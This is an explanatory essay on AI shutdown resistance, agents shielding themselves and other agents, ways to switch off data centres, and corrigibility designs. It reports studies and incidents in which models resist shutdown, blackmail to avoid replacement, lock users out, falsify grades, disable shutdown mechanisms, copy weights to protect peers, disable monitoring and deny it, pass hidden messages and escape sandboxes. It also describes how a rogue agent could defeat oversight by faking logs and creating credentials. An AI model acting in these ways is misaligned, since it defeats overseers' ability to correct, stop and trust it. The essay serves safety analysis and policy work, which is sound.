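1. Some leading AI systems resist shutdown in some situations.
2. Without substantial intervention, some leading future systems will probably do the same.
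3. Without substantial intervention, some leading future systems will probably resist shutdown when their actions would lead to an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction.

Thorstad thinks even sceptics are unlikely to dispute the first two claims. The argument for catastrophe depends on the third, and Thorstad gives four reasons why Palisade's study does little to support it. ShutdownMod, which came out four months later, affects these reasons in different ways.

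ShutdownMod weakens the objection that a single study of a single task can't support such a broad conclusion. It covers 150 tasks and sessions and six kinds of request, and still finds some resistance in every model. But all of the work is software engineering, so nobody knows whether an agent that runs a laboratory or a warehouse would behave the same way.

Thorstad also argues that the problem lay largely with Grok 4, which already had a reputation for being unusually risky. That no longer fits the evidence, because Grok 4's successor, Grok 4.6, was among the most obedient models in October, while Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi resisted most often. But this adds little to the case for catastrophe. The most capable models resisted the most in Palisade's study, whereas the leading American models almost always stopped in October, so resistance doesn't seem to simply grow with ability. The two tests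 are too different to show whether developers have fixed the problem or ShutdownMod is just easier to pass.

The next reason is Google DeepMind's finding that clearer instructions eliminated the resistance. The October results partly support this, because being able to check who was asking made a large difference to most models. But clear instructions were not always enough. Most of the requests were plain orders to stop at once, and some agents carried on even after confirming that the order was genuine. None of the requests gave stopping priority over everything else, so Thorstad could reply that the instructions could have been clearer.

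The remaining reason is that nothing terrible would have happened if the models had kept going. Palisade's models were solving maths problems, and the agents in ShutdownMod were fixing bugs. The October results don't affect this reason. Thorstad adds that a catastrophe would ruin most of the things an agent might care about, including human welfare, so an agent that cared about them would have a strong reason to stop.

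That point is fair for an agent that knows what its actions will lead to, but overseers may want to stop an agent because they have seen a danger it has missed. Kimi put off a shutdown to submit a fix it believed was good, and would presumably have done the same if the fix had contained a dangerous error it hadn't noticed. To support the third claim, researchers could test agents whose work is about to cause serious simulated harm, and vary whether the agents can foresee the harm.

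Even then, if an agent ignores a request to stop, its overseers can end the program themselves, unless the agent has taken away their means of doing so. Palisade's models interfered with an imminent shutdown. None of these tests gave an agent weeks of ordinary work in which to prepare for a possible shutdown.

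## Have AI agents built barriers, locked people out or shielded other AIs?

AI agents have built solid barriers to keep others out, but only in a simulated game. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek. Each game had one to three hiders, one to three seekers, two ramps and three to nine boxes, and the walls and rooms changed from game to game. The hiders gained a point whenever they were all out of sight and lost one whenever a seeker could see any of them. The seekers scored the opposite. Any agent could drag a box or ramp and lock it in place, and only that agent's team could unlock it. During the first 40% of each game, the seekers couldn't move and nobody scored.

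Touching a box earned no points, and nobody told the hiders to build anything. The agents learned only by playing one another, and new strategies appeared in this order:

| Games played so far | Team | New strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Few | Both | Running away and chasing |
| About 25 million | Hiders | Building a shelter from boxes and locking them in place |
| About 100 million | Seekers | Using a ramp to climb into the shelter |
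| About 110 million | Hiders | Dragging the ramps far away and locking them |
| About 380 million | Seekers | Climbing onto a box from a locked ramp and riding the box to the shelter |
| Later | Hiders | Locking every box before building |

In one timed run, the agents needed 132 million games to learn to lock away the ramps, which took 34 hours of training.

The shelters are a clear case of an instrumental strategy. Locking a box helped the hiders only by giving them something to hide behind, and they built before the scoring began, so the work could only improve their score later. Only the hiders could unlock what they had locked. The researchers had expected the locked ramps to end the contest and were surprised when the seekers found a way round them. Baker and colleagues note that the hiders' score kept falling even after they had learned to lock the boxes, probably because teams of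 one or two hiders often couldn't lock them all before the seekers were released.

The game is much weaker evidence about whether an agent would shut out its overseers. The seekers were other players, made opponents by the rules, and the people in charge could end the training at any time. The designers also supplied the boxes and the locks. The hiders needed about 25 million games of trial and error to discover the shelter, whereas a warehouse agent that failed in its first attempt to lock out the owner would probably not get a second.

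### A button that disables the off switch

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic et al., 2017) describes a much simpler world that does contain an off switch. An agent has to cross a warehouse, drawn as a grid of squares, to reach a goal worth 50 points, and it loses a point for every step. The route goes through a narrow corridor where the agent often has to stop to avoid running into workers. The off switch is a square in the corridor that has a 50% chance of freezing the agent until the game ends at step 100. The agent can take a detour to step on a button that disables the off switch.

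The direct route takes 8 steps and the detour 12, according to *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which reuses the test. An agent that gets through directly therefore scores 42, one that takes the detour scores 38, and one that freezes scores −100. The direct route averages −29, so an agent maximising its score should take the detour and press the button. The detour would score higher on average even if the chance of being frozen were only 3%.

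Leike and colleagues trained two standard reinforcement learning agents, A2C and Rainbow, and only A2C learned to press the button. A2C learns from how its trips turn out, so it learned that the corridor often ends badly. Rainbow estimates what each move would be worth if the best moves followed. When the corridor square froze the agent, the program recorded this as the agent pushing against a wall. Rainbow therefore learned that pushing against the wall was useless, but still expected a step forward to take it to the goal.

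Rainbow ignored the interruptions only after the researchers made a small change, so that it learned from the move it was forced to make instead of the move it had chosen. The two agents had the same reward and incentive, but this technical detail determined which of them disabled its off switch. An agent's incentives alone may therefore not be enough to predict its behaviour. The experiment also used a very small world, in which the researchers had placed the button for the agent to find.

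### Locking out users who do wrong

Language models don't have to find a button by chance, because their training data describes passwords, managers and regulators. When a developer releases a model, it often publishes a system card, which describes the tests it ran. In the 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic reports that the model would frequently take drastic action if three conditions held: its users were doing something seriously wrong, it could run commands on a computer, and its instructions included something like "take initiative" or "act boldly". It would lock users out of systems it had access to and send mass emails to journalists and law enforcement.

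In one simulation, the model worked for a drug company and found evidence that executives planned to hide serious side effects from regulators. Before the user could intervene, it emailed the regulators and a news organisation. Its instructions were to follow its conscience even when this conflicted with routine procedures. With subtler instructions, it took similar but somewhat less extreme steps.

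The model locked people out because of what they were doing, not to protect itself. So the case is weak evidence that agents protect themselves to finish their work, but it does show another way a barrier can arise. The person committing the fraud may also be entitled to switch the agent off. The agent may also be wrong. Suppose the warehouse agent finds two sets of delivery figures and concludes that the site manager is falsifying records, when one set is test data. A well-meaning agent would then lock out an honest overseer. Anthropic similarly says that such intervention is perhaps appropriate in principle but could misfire when an agent has incomplete or misleading information.

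Anthropic also looked for surprising, high-impact actions in 414 conversations that an AI auditor held with each model. It found 58 with Claude Opus 4, compared with 42 and 45 with two earlier models and 36 with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4. These figures cover every kind of drastic action, so the number of lock-outs may be far lower. The auditor was also trying to provoke misbehaviour.

### Blackmail to avoid replacement

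Other tests in the same system card did threaten the model itself. Claude Opus 4 worked as an assistant at a fictional company and read emails implying that a new system would soon replace it, and that the engineer in charge was having an affair. Its instructions told it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. Even when the emails said that the new system was more capable and shared Claude's values, Claude tried to blackmail the engineer in 84% of runs. It did so more often when the emails implied that the new system had different values.

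Blackmail is a social barrier, but Anthropic built the scenario so that the model could only blackmail the engineer or accept being replaced. Given more options, the model strongly preferred to plead with decision-makers by email. Anthropic adds that behaviour like this blackmail was difficult to elicit, that the model reasoned about it openly, and that it didn't seem to affect how the model acted in more ordinary situations.

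Later in 2025, Anthropic reported similar tests on 16 models from several developers. The models could send emails and read sensitive data without asking anyone, according to *The AI kill switch just got harder to find* (Rogelberg, 2026). Models from more than one developer blackmailed officials or leaked information to competitors, sometimes despite explicit instructions not to. Anthropic said it had not seen such behaviour in actual use of Claude.

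Aengus Lynch, who worked on the tests, said that either a conflict between the agent's goals and the developers' or a threat to replace the agent or reduce its autonomy was enough to produce the behaviour (quoted by thezvi in *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*). Lynch had gone through hundreds of prompts to get Claude to blackmail anyone, and was shocked to find that the same prompts worked on every other leading model.

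The researchers kept the prompts that worked in that search, so a figure like 84% shouldn't be treated as an estimate of what happens in offices. But prompts written for Claude also worked on other companies' models, which makes the results harder to dismiss as a quirk of one company's training. Google DeepMind later found that such scheming almost disappears when prompts don't stress the goal, which suggests that the wording mattered a great deal. The follow-up, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), moves from shutdown to four new cases, in which models sabotaged code, assisted fraud, mislabelled material and coached whistleblowers.

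### Protecting another model

An agent can also be hard to stop because another agent protects it. Potter and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*. A model working at a fictional company had to either grade another AI agent or manage the server that held the other agent's weights. If the model did its job faithfully, the other agent would be shut down or deleted, and nobody had asked the model to prevent that.

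The model learned about the other agent from company records or from a summary of its own past work. These described how well the two had worked together, with a trust score of 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of 10. The researchers counted four kinds of misbehaviour:

- falsifying the other agent's results
- disabling the mechanism that would shut it down
- behaving honestly only when people seemed to be watching
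- copying its weights to another server without permission

The first version of the study covered seven models, and the later conference version added an eighth. All of them protected the other agent to some degree. Kahn reports the highest rates for two Google models. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism for a trusted partner in 99.7% of trials, and Gemini 3 Pro copied a partner's weights in up to 97%. Every model gave some protection, though less, even to partners with a record of being uncooperative. Claude Haiku 4.5 instead mostly refused the task openly, calling the shutdown unethical and arguing that the other agent deserved an appeal.

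The presence of another agent also made models more likely to protect themselves. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown mechanism in 31% of trials on average when another agent was present, and in 1% when it was alone.

Omohundro and Bostrom's argument doesn't obviously predict any of this, because saving another agent doesn't help a model with the task of grading it. Potter and colleagues therefore describe peer preservation as an unassigned goal that overrides the assigned one. They don't know where it comes from, but suggest that the models could be playing a role, repeating patterns from human writing, overgeneralising their training to avoid harm, or acting on a real motive to preserve others.

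### Would a model do the same for a person?

*Peer-Preservation in LLMs*, a replication, replaced the other agent with a human employee who would lose their job if the model gave them a low grade. Across four models, it found no significant difference between how much they protected people and how much they protected AIs. This counts against the idea that AIs favour other AIs. It fits better with an exaggerated reluctance to harm a colleague, or a habit of being lenient with one. But with about 50 runs in each condition, the study could easily have missed a difference of up to 20 percentage points.

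The replication also confirmed, in most scenarios, the main result that models protected trusted partners more than distrusted ones. Its rates were within 10 percentage points of the original for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5, but more than 20 points off for Gemini 3 Flash. Potter's team also got different results when it reran its own experiment unchanged on Gemini 3 Flash, perhaps because Google had updated the model. The 99.7% is therefore best read as a result for one model at one time.

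More capable models may not be more protective of other AIs. Within a family of Qwen models ranging from 2 billion to 397 billion parameters, the larger ones generally protected their partners less, though the decline wasn't steady. Longer reasoning made Gemini 3 Flash more protective but made GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5 less so. The misbehaviour doesn't look accidental, because when Kimi K2.5 misbehaved, its written reasoning nearly always included an acknowledgement that it was going against its instructions and a justification for doing so.

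Whatever the cause, peer preservation matters for companies that use one agent to supervise another. If the warehouse owner relies on a second agent for a weekly report on the first, and the second inflates the grades, the owner won't know there is a reason to press the stop button, even if the button works. Using a different model as the supervisor may not be enough, because protection grew with a good working relationship. Two agents that share a warehouse for a year will have a long record of cooperation. An owner could hide that record from the supervisor, or keep replacing the supervisor with a fresh copy.

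### What has happened outside planned tests?

Press reports and incident databases often mix experiments with real events. The OECD's *Frontier AI Models Exhibit Peer-Preservation, Defy Shutdown Orders* (2026) is an entry in a monitor of AI incidents and hazards, but it describes the university experiment, in which the company and the threatened agents were made up. Broad categories cause similar confusion. Rogelberg cites a report by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, which found 698 cases in 180,000 transcripts where an AI system deceived people, acted covertly or went against its user's intentions. An agent that quietly edited the wrong file could count as one of these cases, so we can't tell from the total how many agents kept anyone out.

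In the better-documented cases of 2026, a developer disclosed what its own agents had done. The case closest to a barrier became public in October. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that agents weakened OpenAI's internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, and that one later denied it. Kitson's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that two agents were involved.

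A weakened monitor acts as a barrier because overseers can't stop behaviour they don't see. It is much less clear whether the agents meant it as one. An agent might turn off a monitor just because it interferes with a task. The denial looks more suspicious, since an agent that was only clearing an obstacle would have little reason to hide it. But language models also give false accounts of their work when they have nothing to gain, so one denial doesn't prove that the agent meant to create a barrier.

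Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* reports on an earlier case, in which agents that OpenAI was testing discovered that they could leave messages for later agents in the company's systems, and used this to exchange credentials and strategies. Researchers dealing with a server outage wiped the messages without knowing they existed. Within two days the agents had found another way to communicate. They eventually got out of the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

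The researchers weren't trying to stop the agents when they deleted the messages, so the agents weren't defying them. The agents were restoring something useful that had disappeared. But the episode suggests that such a group could be hard to stop, because what one agent had learned was stored outside it, and shutting down that agent wouldn't have removed it. In Apollo Research's tests a year earlier, an early version of Claude Opus 4 had done something cruder, leaving hidden notes for future copies of itself. Apollo thought those attempts would probably have failed in practice, but OpenAI's agents managed something similar in a working system.

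In September, another OpenAI agent reached the internet from a training environment that should have contained it. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, reports that it ran for two and a half hours before the company stopped it. The delay is evidence about how ready OpenAI was. It would be evidence about the agent only if the agent had caused it, since people can take that long to stop a program that doesn't resist if they notice late or have to work out which machine to turn off.

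Some stories about "rogue" agents don't involve overseers. Axios also describes an Australian man who asked his AI assistant to move him up the waiting list for a fitness class. The assistant found a flaw in the booking system and removed a stranger from the list. This was wrong, but the assistant was doing what its user had asked, and he could have switched it off at any time.

There is no publicly documented case of an AI agent deliberately building a physical barrier against its overseers, such as by barring a server room, hiring guards or installing a generator so that people couldn't turn it off. Even the model that controlled Palisade's robot dog interfered only with software.

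This is limited reassurance, because most agents work entirely through computers and any barrier they built would rarely be physical. Companies also don't have to publish everything that goes wrong.

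## Could people still switch off an AI running in a modern data centre?

The company running the AI could usually switch it off, probably within minutes. People outside the company would find this much harder, because engineers build data centres to keep working through almost any interruption. People may therefore have already built barriers that would benefit an agent.

Suppose the warehouse agent runs on rented computers in a data centre instead of servers in the owner's back room. If mains power fails, batteries take over immediately and diesel generators start soon afterwards. If the agent's program crashes, other software restarts it, on a different machine if necessary. The owner may also pay for standby copies in two other cities, in case of a fire or a flood. Fences, guards and locked cages keep strangers away from the machines.

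Running an agent at three sites is a sensible way to keep it available. If each site is out of action 0.1% of the time, and their failures are independent, all three will be down together only a billionth of the time. But anyone who wants to stop the agent has to stop it in three cities. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) says "There's no single plug to pull" because powerful AI systems already run across many computers.

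An overseer who controls the account can still tell the restarting software to stop the agent at all three sites, even if the generators keep the machines powered. Backup systems become barriers when the people who control the account can't or won't stop the agent and someone else has to.

### Six steps, ending with the power supply

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from the Climate Solutions Lab at Brown University, examines how US authorities could stop an AI system that had escaped its operators' control. It describes six escalating steps. Cutting the electricity comes last because it is the least precise and most costly.

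| Step | Who acts | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect and monitor the problem | The developer, or the company using the AI | The AI hides what it is doing, or nobody is watching closely enough |
| 2. Voluntarily disconnect the AI from networks and cancel its credentials | The developer or cloud provider | The AI has accounts or digital keys that nobody knows about |
| 3. Shut down the model | The developer | Copies are already running on machines the developer doesn't control |
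| 4. Shut down the facility | The data centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order would take time |
| 5. Force others to disconnect the site from the internet | Internet carriers and exchanges, and the data centre operator | Many private companies have to act, a single missed connection is a problem, and the legal powers are unsuitable or untested |
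| 6. Cut the site off from the grid | The electricity company, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the AI uses computers outside the US |

Colgan and colleagues see signs from testing that agents may be able to get round monitoring, and they note that agents have already acquired and used credentials their operators didn't know about. The first two steps are therefore not especially secure.

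Six steps offer less protection than they may seem to, because a capable agent could make several fail together. If each of the first five failed one time in five, independently of the others, all five would fail in only about 1 case in 3,000. But if the agent falsified the monitoring reports, the developer would see no reason to cancel a password or shut down the model, so the first three steps would fail at once. Treating those three as a single step raises the chance of all five failing to 1 in 125. Colgan and colleagues argue that a hostile system would deliberately try to cause such a failure. It could also persuade, deceive or coerce the people who might otherwise order a shutdown.

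Sometimes an agent wouldn't have to build defences against being stopped. *Can we just pull the plug?*, on the companion website to the AI-risk book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that it is hard to get companies to turn off their sources of revenue.

### An agent on rented machines

Colgan and colleagues consider a moderately dangerous AI running on machines that people can identify. They don't base their argument on an AI that threatens civilisation, because officials might quickly disregard the legal obstacles in that case.

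In their example, a mid-sized firm licenses a leading developer's model and trains it further for commercial cyber operations. The firm runs the resulting agent on rented capacity in a colocation data centre, a building where many companies keep their computers. The licence limits what the firm may build and sell, but it gives the developer no control over the finished agent or its hardware, so the developer can't shut the agent down.

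Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems. It creates more credentials for itself under the firm's verified billing account, so nobody has a complete list of what it can access. It starts extracting payments disguised as consulting fees, and adapts faster than the people defending against it. Throughout, it gives the firm false logs, and the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong.

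The data centre operator could still turn off the machines. But the agent belongs to a paying customer and the complaints come from strangers, so the operator would probably call the customer, who would check the logs and reply that everything was fine.

If the firm believed the victims, it could end the danger quickly by asking the operator to switch off the firm's rented machines. How long the danger lasts therefore depends on how long the firm takes to distrust its own monitoring. A hospital with good evidence of a break-in might convince the firm in an afternoon. If the firm called its lawyers first, the agent could keep running for another week.

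### Why a legal order might come too late

If private companies don't act voluntarily, Colgan and colleagues think the realistic route to a shutdown is through the courts. They call cutting grid power "at best a weak backstop" and conclude that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully do it fast enough. They identify five reasons an order could fail, including the difficulty of finding the agent, backup power at the site, and several legal and institutional uncertainties.

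Finding the agent is difficult partly because running a model takes far less computing than training it, so the sites that could run a dangerous agent are smaller, more numerous and less visible than those that could have trained it. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) suggests tracing a rogue system through its IP address, the number that identifies a connection to the internet. In the best case, the system is running in a few data centres that are easy to locate, but the search could also be "very difficult or effectively impossible".

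Even if officials knew where an AI was running, they would need a law that let them switch it off. Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) explains that the rules for the US grid weren't written for an urgent need to disconnect an industrial site, or for the possibility that computers in one building could harm people thousands of miles away. *The Law of Stop* (2026) lists six places where people could intervene in a running agent, and finds that no legal instrument in force covers the servers, the computing hardware or the power supply.

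An electricity company can physically disconnect a customer, so an official might persuade it to cut the power first and answer to a court later. This is more plausible if the agent is crashing aeroplanes than if it is collecting fake consulting fees. A colocation site may also hold a hospital's records or run a bank's payments, so a manager who cut its power because of a mistaken warning could do serious harm and face expensive lawsuits.

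Colgan and colleagues argue that current policy proposals don't solve this because they focus on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how anyone would carry out the decision. DW reports that the proposed AI Kill Switch Act, for instance, would have companies disable or slow down technical processes and doesn't involve a physical switch.

Heatmap adds that a rogue agent might copy itself elsewhere while officials waited for a court order. If its weights took up one terabyte, copying them would take a little over two hours at one gigabit a second, but more than nine days at ten megabits a second. Limiting outgoing data before an emergency could therefore gain more time than getting a court order faster. The agent would also need access to suitable computers at the other end.

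Colgan and colleagues limit their analysis to agents that couldn't quickly re-establish themselves elsewhere. Pulling the plug is unlikely to work against an agent that can move before people detect it and issue an order, and they say some agents already seem able to move rapidly to almost any device. They also consider only the domestic powers of US authorities, so their conclusions may not hold in a country whose government owns the grid or has broader emergency powers.

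### What happens when data centres leave the grid?

Three accidents in Virginia give a good idea of what cutting the power would do. At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, equipment failed on a high-voltage line. Repeated automatic attempts to reconnect the line caused six faults in 82 seconds. None lasted longer than 66 milliseconds, but data centres using about 1,500 megawatts (MW) switched to backup power.

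NERC's *Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, a review by the body that sets reliability standards for the North American grid, found that the data centres' own protection systems, not the electricity company's equipment, had disconnected them. Some of these systems count disturbances and typically move the site to backup power after three within a minute. The site then stays on backup power until somebody reconnects it by hand. The first three disturbances that evening came within 16 seconds, and about 1,260 MW of demand stayed off the grid for hours.

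The computers can keep running because the backup has two stages. Batteries take over instantly, but they only need to last through a brief disturbance or until a generator starts. Some sites instead use a heavy spinning flywheel, which supplies electricity while a diesel engine starts.

Another 1,500 MW of demand left the grid in a similar event on 17 February 2025. The largest event came on 22 July 2026, after a mechanical failure took a single line out of service. PJM, which operates the grid in Virginia and a dozen other states, reports that data centres using 2,970 MW switched to backup power first. This raised the grid's voltage, which caused a further 1,099 MW of demand to leave. Total demand on PJM's grid fell by almost 4%, from 99,984 MW to 96,205 MW.

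Cutting data centres off from the grid can remove thousands of megawatts of demand without turning off their computers. If a site stores enough diesel for two days, an agent there can keep running for two more days, or longer if tankers keep arriving. Officials could turn the tankers back, but they would need legal authority for that too.

These accidents don't show how long a site could run on backup power, because every operator was free to reconnect and could buy more fuel. Backup equipment sometimes fails, and a company may decide it isn't worth buying for a training run that can restart from a saved copy. Cutting the power might therefore stop some sites immediately, but the authorities couldn't rely on it.

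Disconnecting a data centre would also affect other people. 404 Media's *Data Centers Are Easy to Build* describes lights flickering in homes from Washington to Chicago when a data centre disconnected from PJM's grid. But in July 2026, PJM brought supply and demand back within its limits in nine minutes, well within the 30 that the standard allows. A planned disconnection should be easier to handle, since grid operators could reduce generation at the same moment. The risk to the grid is a reason to warn the operators first, but probably not a strong reason to leave a dangerous agent running.

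Regulators are working on these events for a different reason, to keep the grid stable. PJM expects new standards in 2027 to require data centres to stay connected through minor faults. This should reduce accidental switches to backup power, but data centres will still have their generators. PJM has also proposed making data centres use their generators when electricity runs dangerously short, according to a Reuters report reposted in Slashdot's *US Grid Operator PJM Proposes Forcing Data Center Off Grid During Emergencies*. That would free electricity for other customers but wouldn't stop an agent, because the generators would keep the computers running.

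Even limited demands on data centres can meet resistance. *Federal Regulators Block Data-center Power Restrictions as Grid Faces Blackout Emergency* (Kyrylenko, 2026) reports that federal regulators rejected a plan to give data centres more responsibility during power shortages.

### Sites with their own power stations

The electricity company may supply little or no power that it could cut off at some new campuses. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* reports that 59 data centres with a combined capacity of about 90 gigawatts (GW) plan to build their own power supply, though most wouldn't necessarily depend on it. A separate count by Occam Edge, a firm that analyses infrastructure risks, found 12 projects with on-site power as their main supply. Their combined announced capacity is 10.6 GW, nearly three times the demand that left PJM's grid in July 2026.

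A site like this still depends on somebody outside. If it burns gas, the pipeline company can close a valve. In New Mexico, an official rejected a pipeline that would have supplied fuel cells at a 2.5 GW campus for Oracle and OpenAI, and the rejection could contribute to a delay of years. But closing a valve, like cutting a power line, may not stop a working site right away, because backup generators can keep it running. When the gas turbines failed at a much smaller off-grid data centre in Virginia, it ran on backup diesel generators for 24 hours.

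The energy investor Jigar Shah expects that much of the announced off-grid capacity will not be built. A campus in Abilene, Texas, that Crusoe developed for OpenAI reportedly went offline for days at a time because of problems with power and cooling equipment. xAI's Colossus 1 started off the grid and has since connected to it. 404 Media notes that a skilled builder can finish a data centre in under a year, while the power generation to run it could take a decade. Companies in a hurry may therefore use grid power where they can get it.

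The law could also make independence from the grid more attractive. Reason's *data centers use lots of electricity* (2026) describes a Senate bill that would exempt some electricity suppliers from federal regulation if they don't connect to the main grid. Such a supplier would have even less obligation to follow an emergency order written for the grid.

### What a power cut leaves running

Switching off an agent's computers doesn't undo what it has already done. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes between stopping a component and stopping the wider process it belongs to, which may involve other systems and organisations. If the warehouse agent has hired forty lorries for tomorrow morning, the lorries will still turn up. In the example from Colgan and colleagues, the credentials the agent created would still work after its machines were switched off, and a copy of the agent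 running elsewhere could use them.

Cutting the power may also make the cleanup harder. *The Law of Stop* warns that it can corrupt the logs investigators would need to find out what the agent had broken into. An orderly shutdown by the operator could save those logs first. So there's a good case for trying other methods before cutting the power, even where the law allows it, unless the agent is doing too much damage to wait.

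### The same walls keep out thieves and inspectors

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, recommends that developers prepare rapid and flexible ways to contain an AI and that governments strengthen the protection of model weights. Both recommendations are sensible, but they can conflict.

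A developer can use thick walls, armed guards and a short list of people allowed inside to make a model's weights harder to steal. The same precautions will delay a government engineer who arrives to turn the machines off. Karnofsky imagined AIs acquiring a headquarters that outsiders would hesitate to attack, but an agent in a well-guarded data centre would already have some of that protection.

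Suppose an official arrives at three in the morning with a court order to shut down a hall of computers. The guard has never seen such an order, and the manager isn't answering the phone. Accepting the order means that a spy with a good forgery could get in too, but refusing it would delay the shutdown in a real emergency.

Most of the language models in ShutdownMod handled this problem better once they could check a digital signature. A data centre's operators could likewise agree in advance who may order a shutdown and how the guards can verify the order at any hour. Regular drills would show whether the arrangement works and make the guards familiar with such orders.

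A remote switch would avoid an argument at the data centre's gate, but it would give attackers another target. A 2026 Washington Examiner opinion article, *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it*, opposes forcing companies to build one into their AI systems. An attacker who captured the switch could turn off services that hospitals and airports had come to depend on. This is a strong reason to protect the switch but a weaker reason not to have one, because data centres already have administrators who can turn off machines remotely, and an attacker could steal their passwords today.

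### Would officials know when to act?

An off switch only works if someone decides to use it. Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. Governments and developers also disagree about which abilities could lead to loss of control and which warning signs are best. Detection relies mainly on developers' own tests and monitoring, with limited checks by independent evaluators. If an AI gains significant control over resources before anyone notices, containment may fail.

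Suppose shutting down a data centre would cost $50 million, and leaving a rogue agent running would cost $5 billion. A shutdown is then worthwhile if there is more than a 1% chance that the agent is out of control. But if officials acted whenever the chance was 2%, 49 out of 50 shutdowns would be false alarms, and an official who ordered them might well be dismissed before ordering one that was needed. Without an agreed threshold for shutting down, officials will probably wait until they are nearly certain, which may be too late.

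Somani and colleagues recommend a shared definition of loss of control, agreed procedures for escalating a warning, regular exercises, and protection for employees who report problems. They also recommend that governments consider requiring developers to report incidents. Another RAND team has rehearsed the discussion that would follow such a report. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise in which participants, acting as the US National Security Council, had to work out what a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents meant for national security, discuss possible responses and recommend one.

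### If it has already spread around the world

Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, also for RAND, considers an AI that has spread across the world, or soon will, and threatens humanity or the survival of the US government. The paper examines three options that the United States might be able to use alone, at short notice and with global reach. Vermeer leaves out cutting power to individual data centres because it is too local, but accepts that it is probably an important part of any overall strategy.

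One option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth. Each explosion produces an electromagnetic pulse that can induce damaging voltages in electronics on the ground, but the pulse is strong enough over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering the contiguous United States would therefore take roughly 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150.

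Nobody knows how much computing equipment the pulse would destroy. A windowless building with metal siding cuts the strength of the field tenfold, and large data centres, the most likely targets, may be especially well shielded. The pulse would probably do more harm to power lines, which people would need to survive and to fight the AI. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the explosions for the start of a nuclear attack and retaliate. Vermeer thinks the option makes sense only if the AI threatens the existence of humanity or the government and the pulse would hurt the AI more than it would hurt people.

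Shutting down the internet would kill fewer people directly, but it would severely disrupt essential services. The United States could interfere with the systems that direct internet traffic or translate website names into addresses, or it could physically disconnect important equipment. The internet has so many alternative routes that parts of it would probably keep working. If an AI had copies in several countries, they might lose contact with each other but all remain intact.

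The last option is to release a specialised AI to fight the rogue one. The new AI might act as "digital vermin" that competes with the rogue AI for computing resources, or it might hunt the rogue AI down and destroy it. This would be more precise than a nuclear pulse or an internet shutdown, but no one knows whether it would work against a sophisticated opponent, and people could lose control of the new AI as well.

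Vermeer concludes that existing technical tools are unlikely to be reliable against an AI that has already spread worldwide, and that countries need to plan together before a crisis. Getting a court order for a single building seems easy by comparison, even if it takes a week, provided that the agent has not spread beyond the building by then.

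## Can an agent be designed so that it has no reason to resist?

Researchers have designs that remove an agent's reason to resist under stated conditions, but several of them also leave the agent with no reason to keep its off switch working. In the crate example, a barrier helps the agent only if it loses something by being stopped, so the most direct approach is to compensate it for that loss.

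### Compensating the agent for a shutdown

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagines someone with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint of betrayal. To avoid this, a very capable AI would only need to take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person first. Armstrong instead proposes making the AI indifferent to the explosion, so that it has no reason to interfere.

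Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, worked this idea out for an agent with a shutdown button. They want five things from such an agent:

- It shuts down when somebody presses the button.
- It doesn't try to prevent anyone from pressing the button.
- It doesn't press the button itself or try to get it pressed.
- Any other agents it builds also obey shutdown commands.
- Otherwise, it does its normal job as well as it can.

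A fixed reward for shutting down won't achieve this. As with the crates, the agent resists if the reward is too low and tries to get itself stopped if it is too high. Even a reward that is exactly right stops working when the agent's prospects change. For example, an agent that wins the lottery has much more to lose by being switched off.

The compensation therefore has to follow the agent's prospects. Let N be the agent's score for its normal job and S its score for shutting down properly. Its total score is N if nobody presses the button and S + f if somebody does, where

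f = (expected N if nobody presses) − (expected S if somebody presses)

The first term gives the agent the value it could have expected from carrying on. The second cancels the value it expects from shutting down, so the agent has no reason to seek a shutdown. The agent cannot change f after the press, so it still does best by shutting down properly.

In the crate example, an agent that leaves the site manager's permissions alone expects 1 if nobody stops it, and therefore also gets 1 if somebody does. If it builds the barrier, both figures fall to 0.95. Soares and colleagues prove that such an agent will never accept even a small loss to change the chance that somebody presses the button.

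Unfortunately, the agent also won't give up anything to keep the button working. Suppose the warehouse agent is writing software for a fleet of forklifts. Making them halt when somebody presses the button would take time worth 0.01 to the agent. The designers have set a penalty of 100 for forklifts that keep driving after a shutdown.

| | Score if nobody presses | Shutdown score | Compensation f | Total if somebody presses |
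|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forklifts that halt | 0.99 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Forklifts that keep driving | 1.00 | −100 | 101.00 | 1.00 |

The compensation cancels the penalty, so the agent builds forklifts that nobody can stop. For the same reason, it wouldn't spend a minute reattaching a loose wire behind its own stop button.

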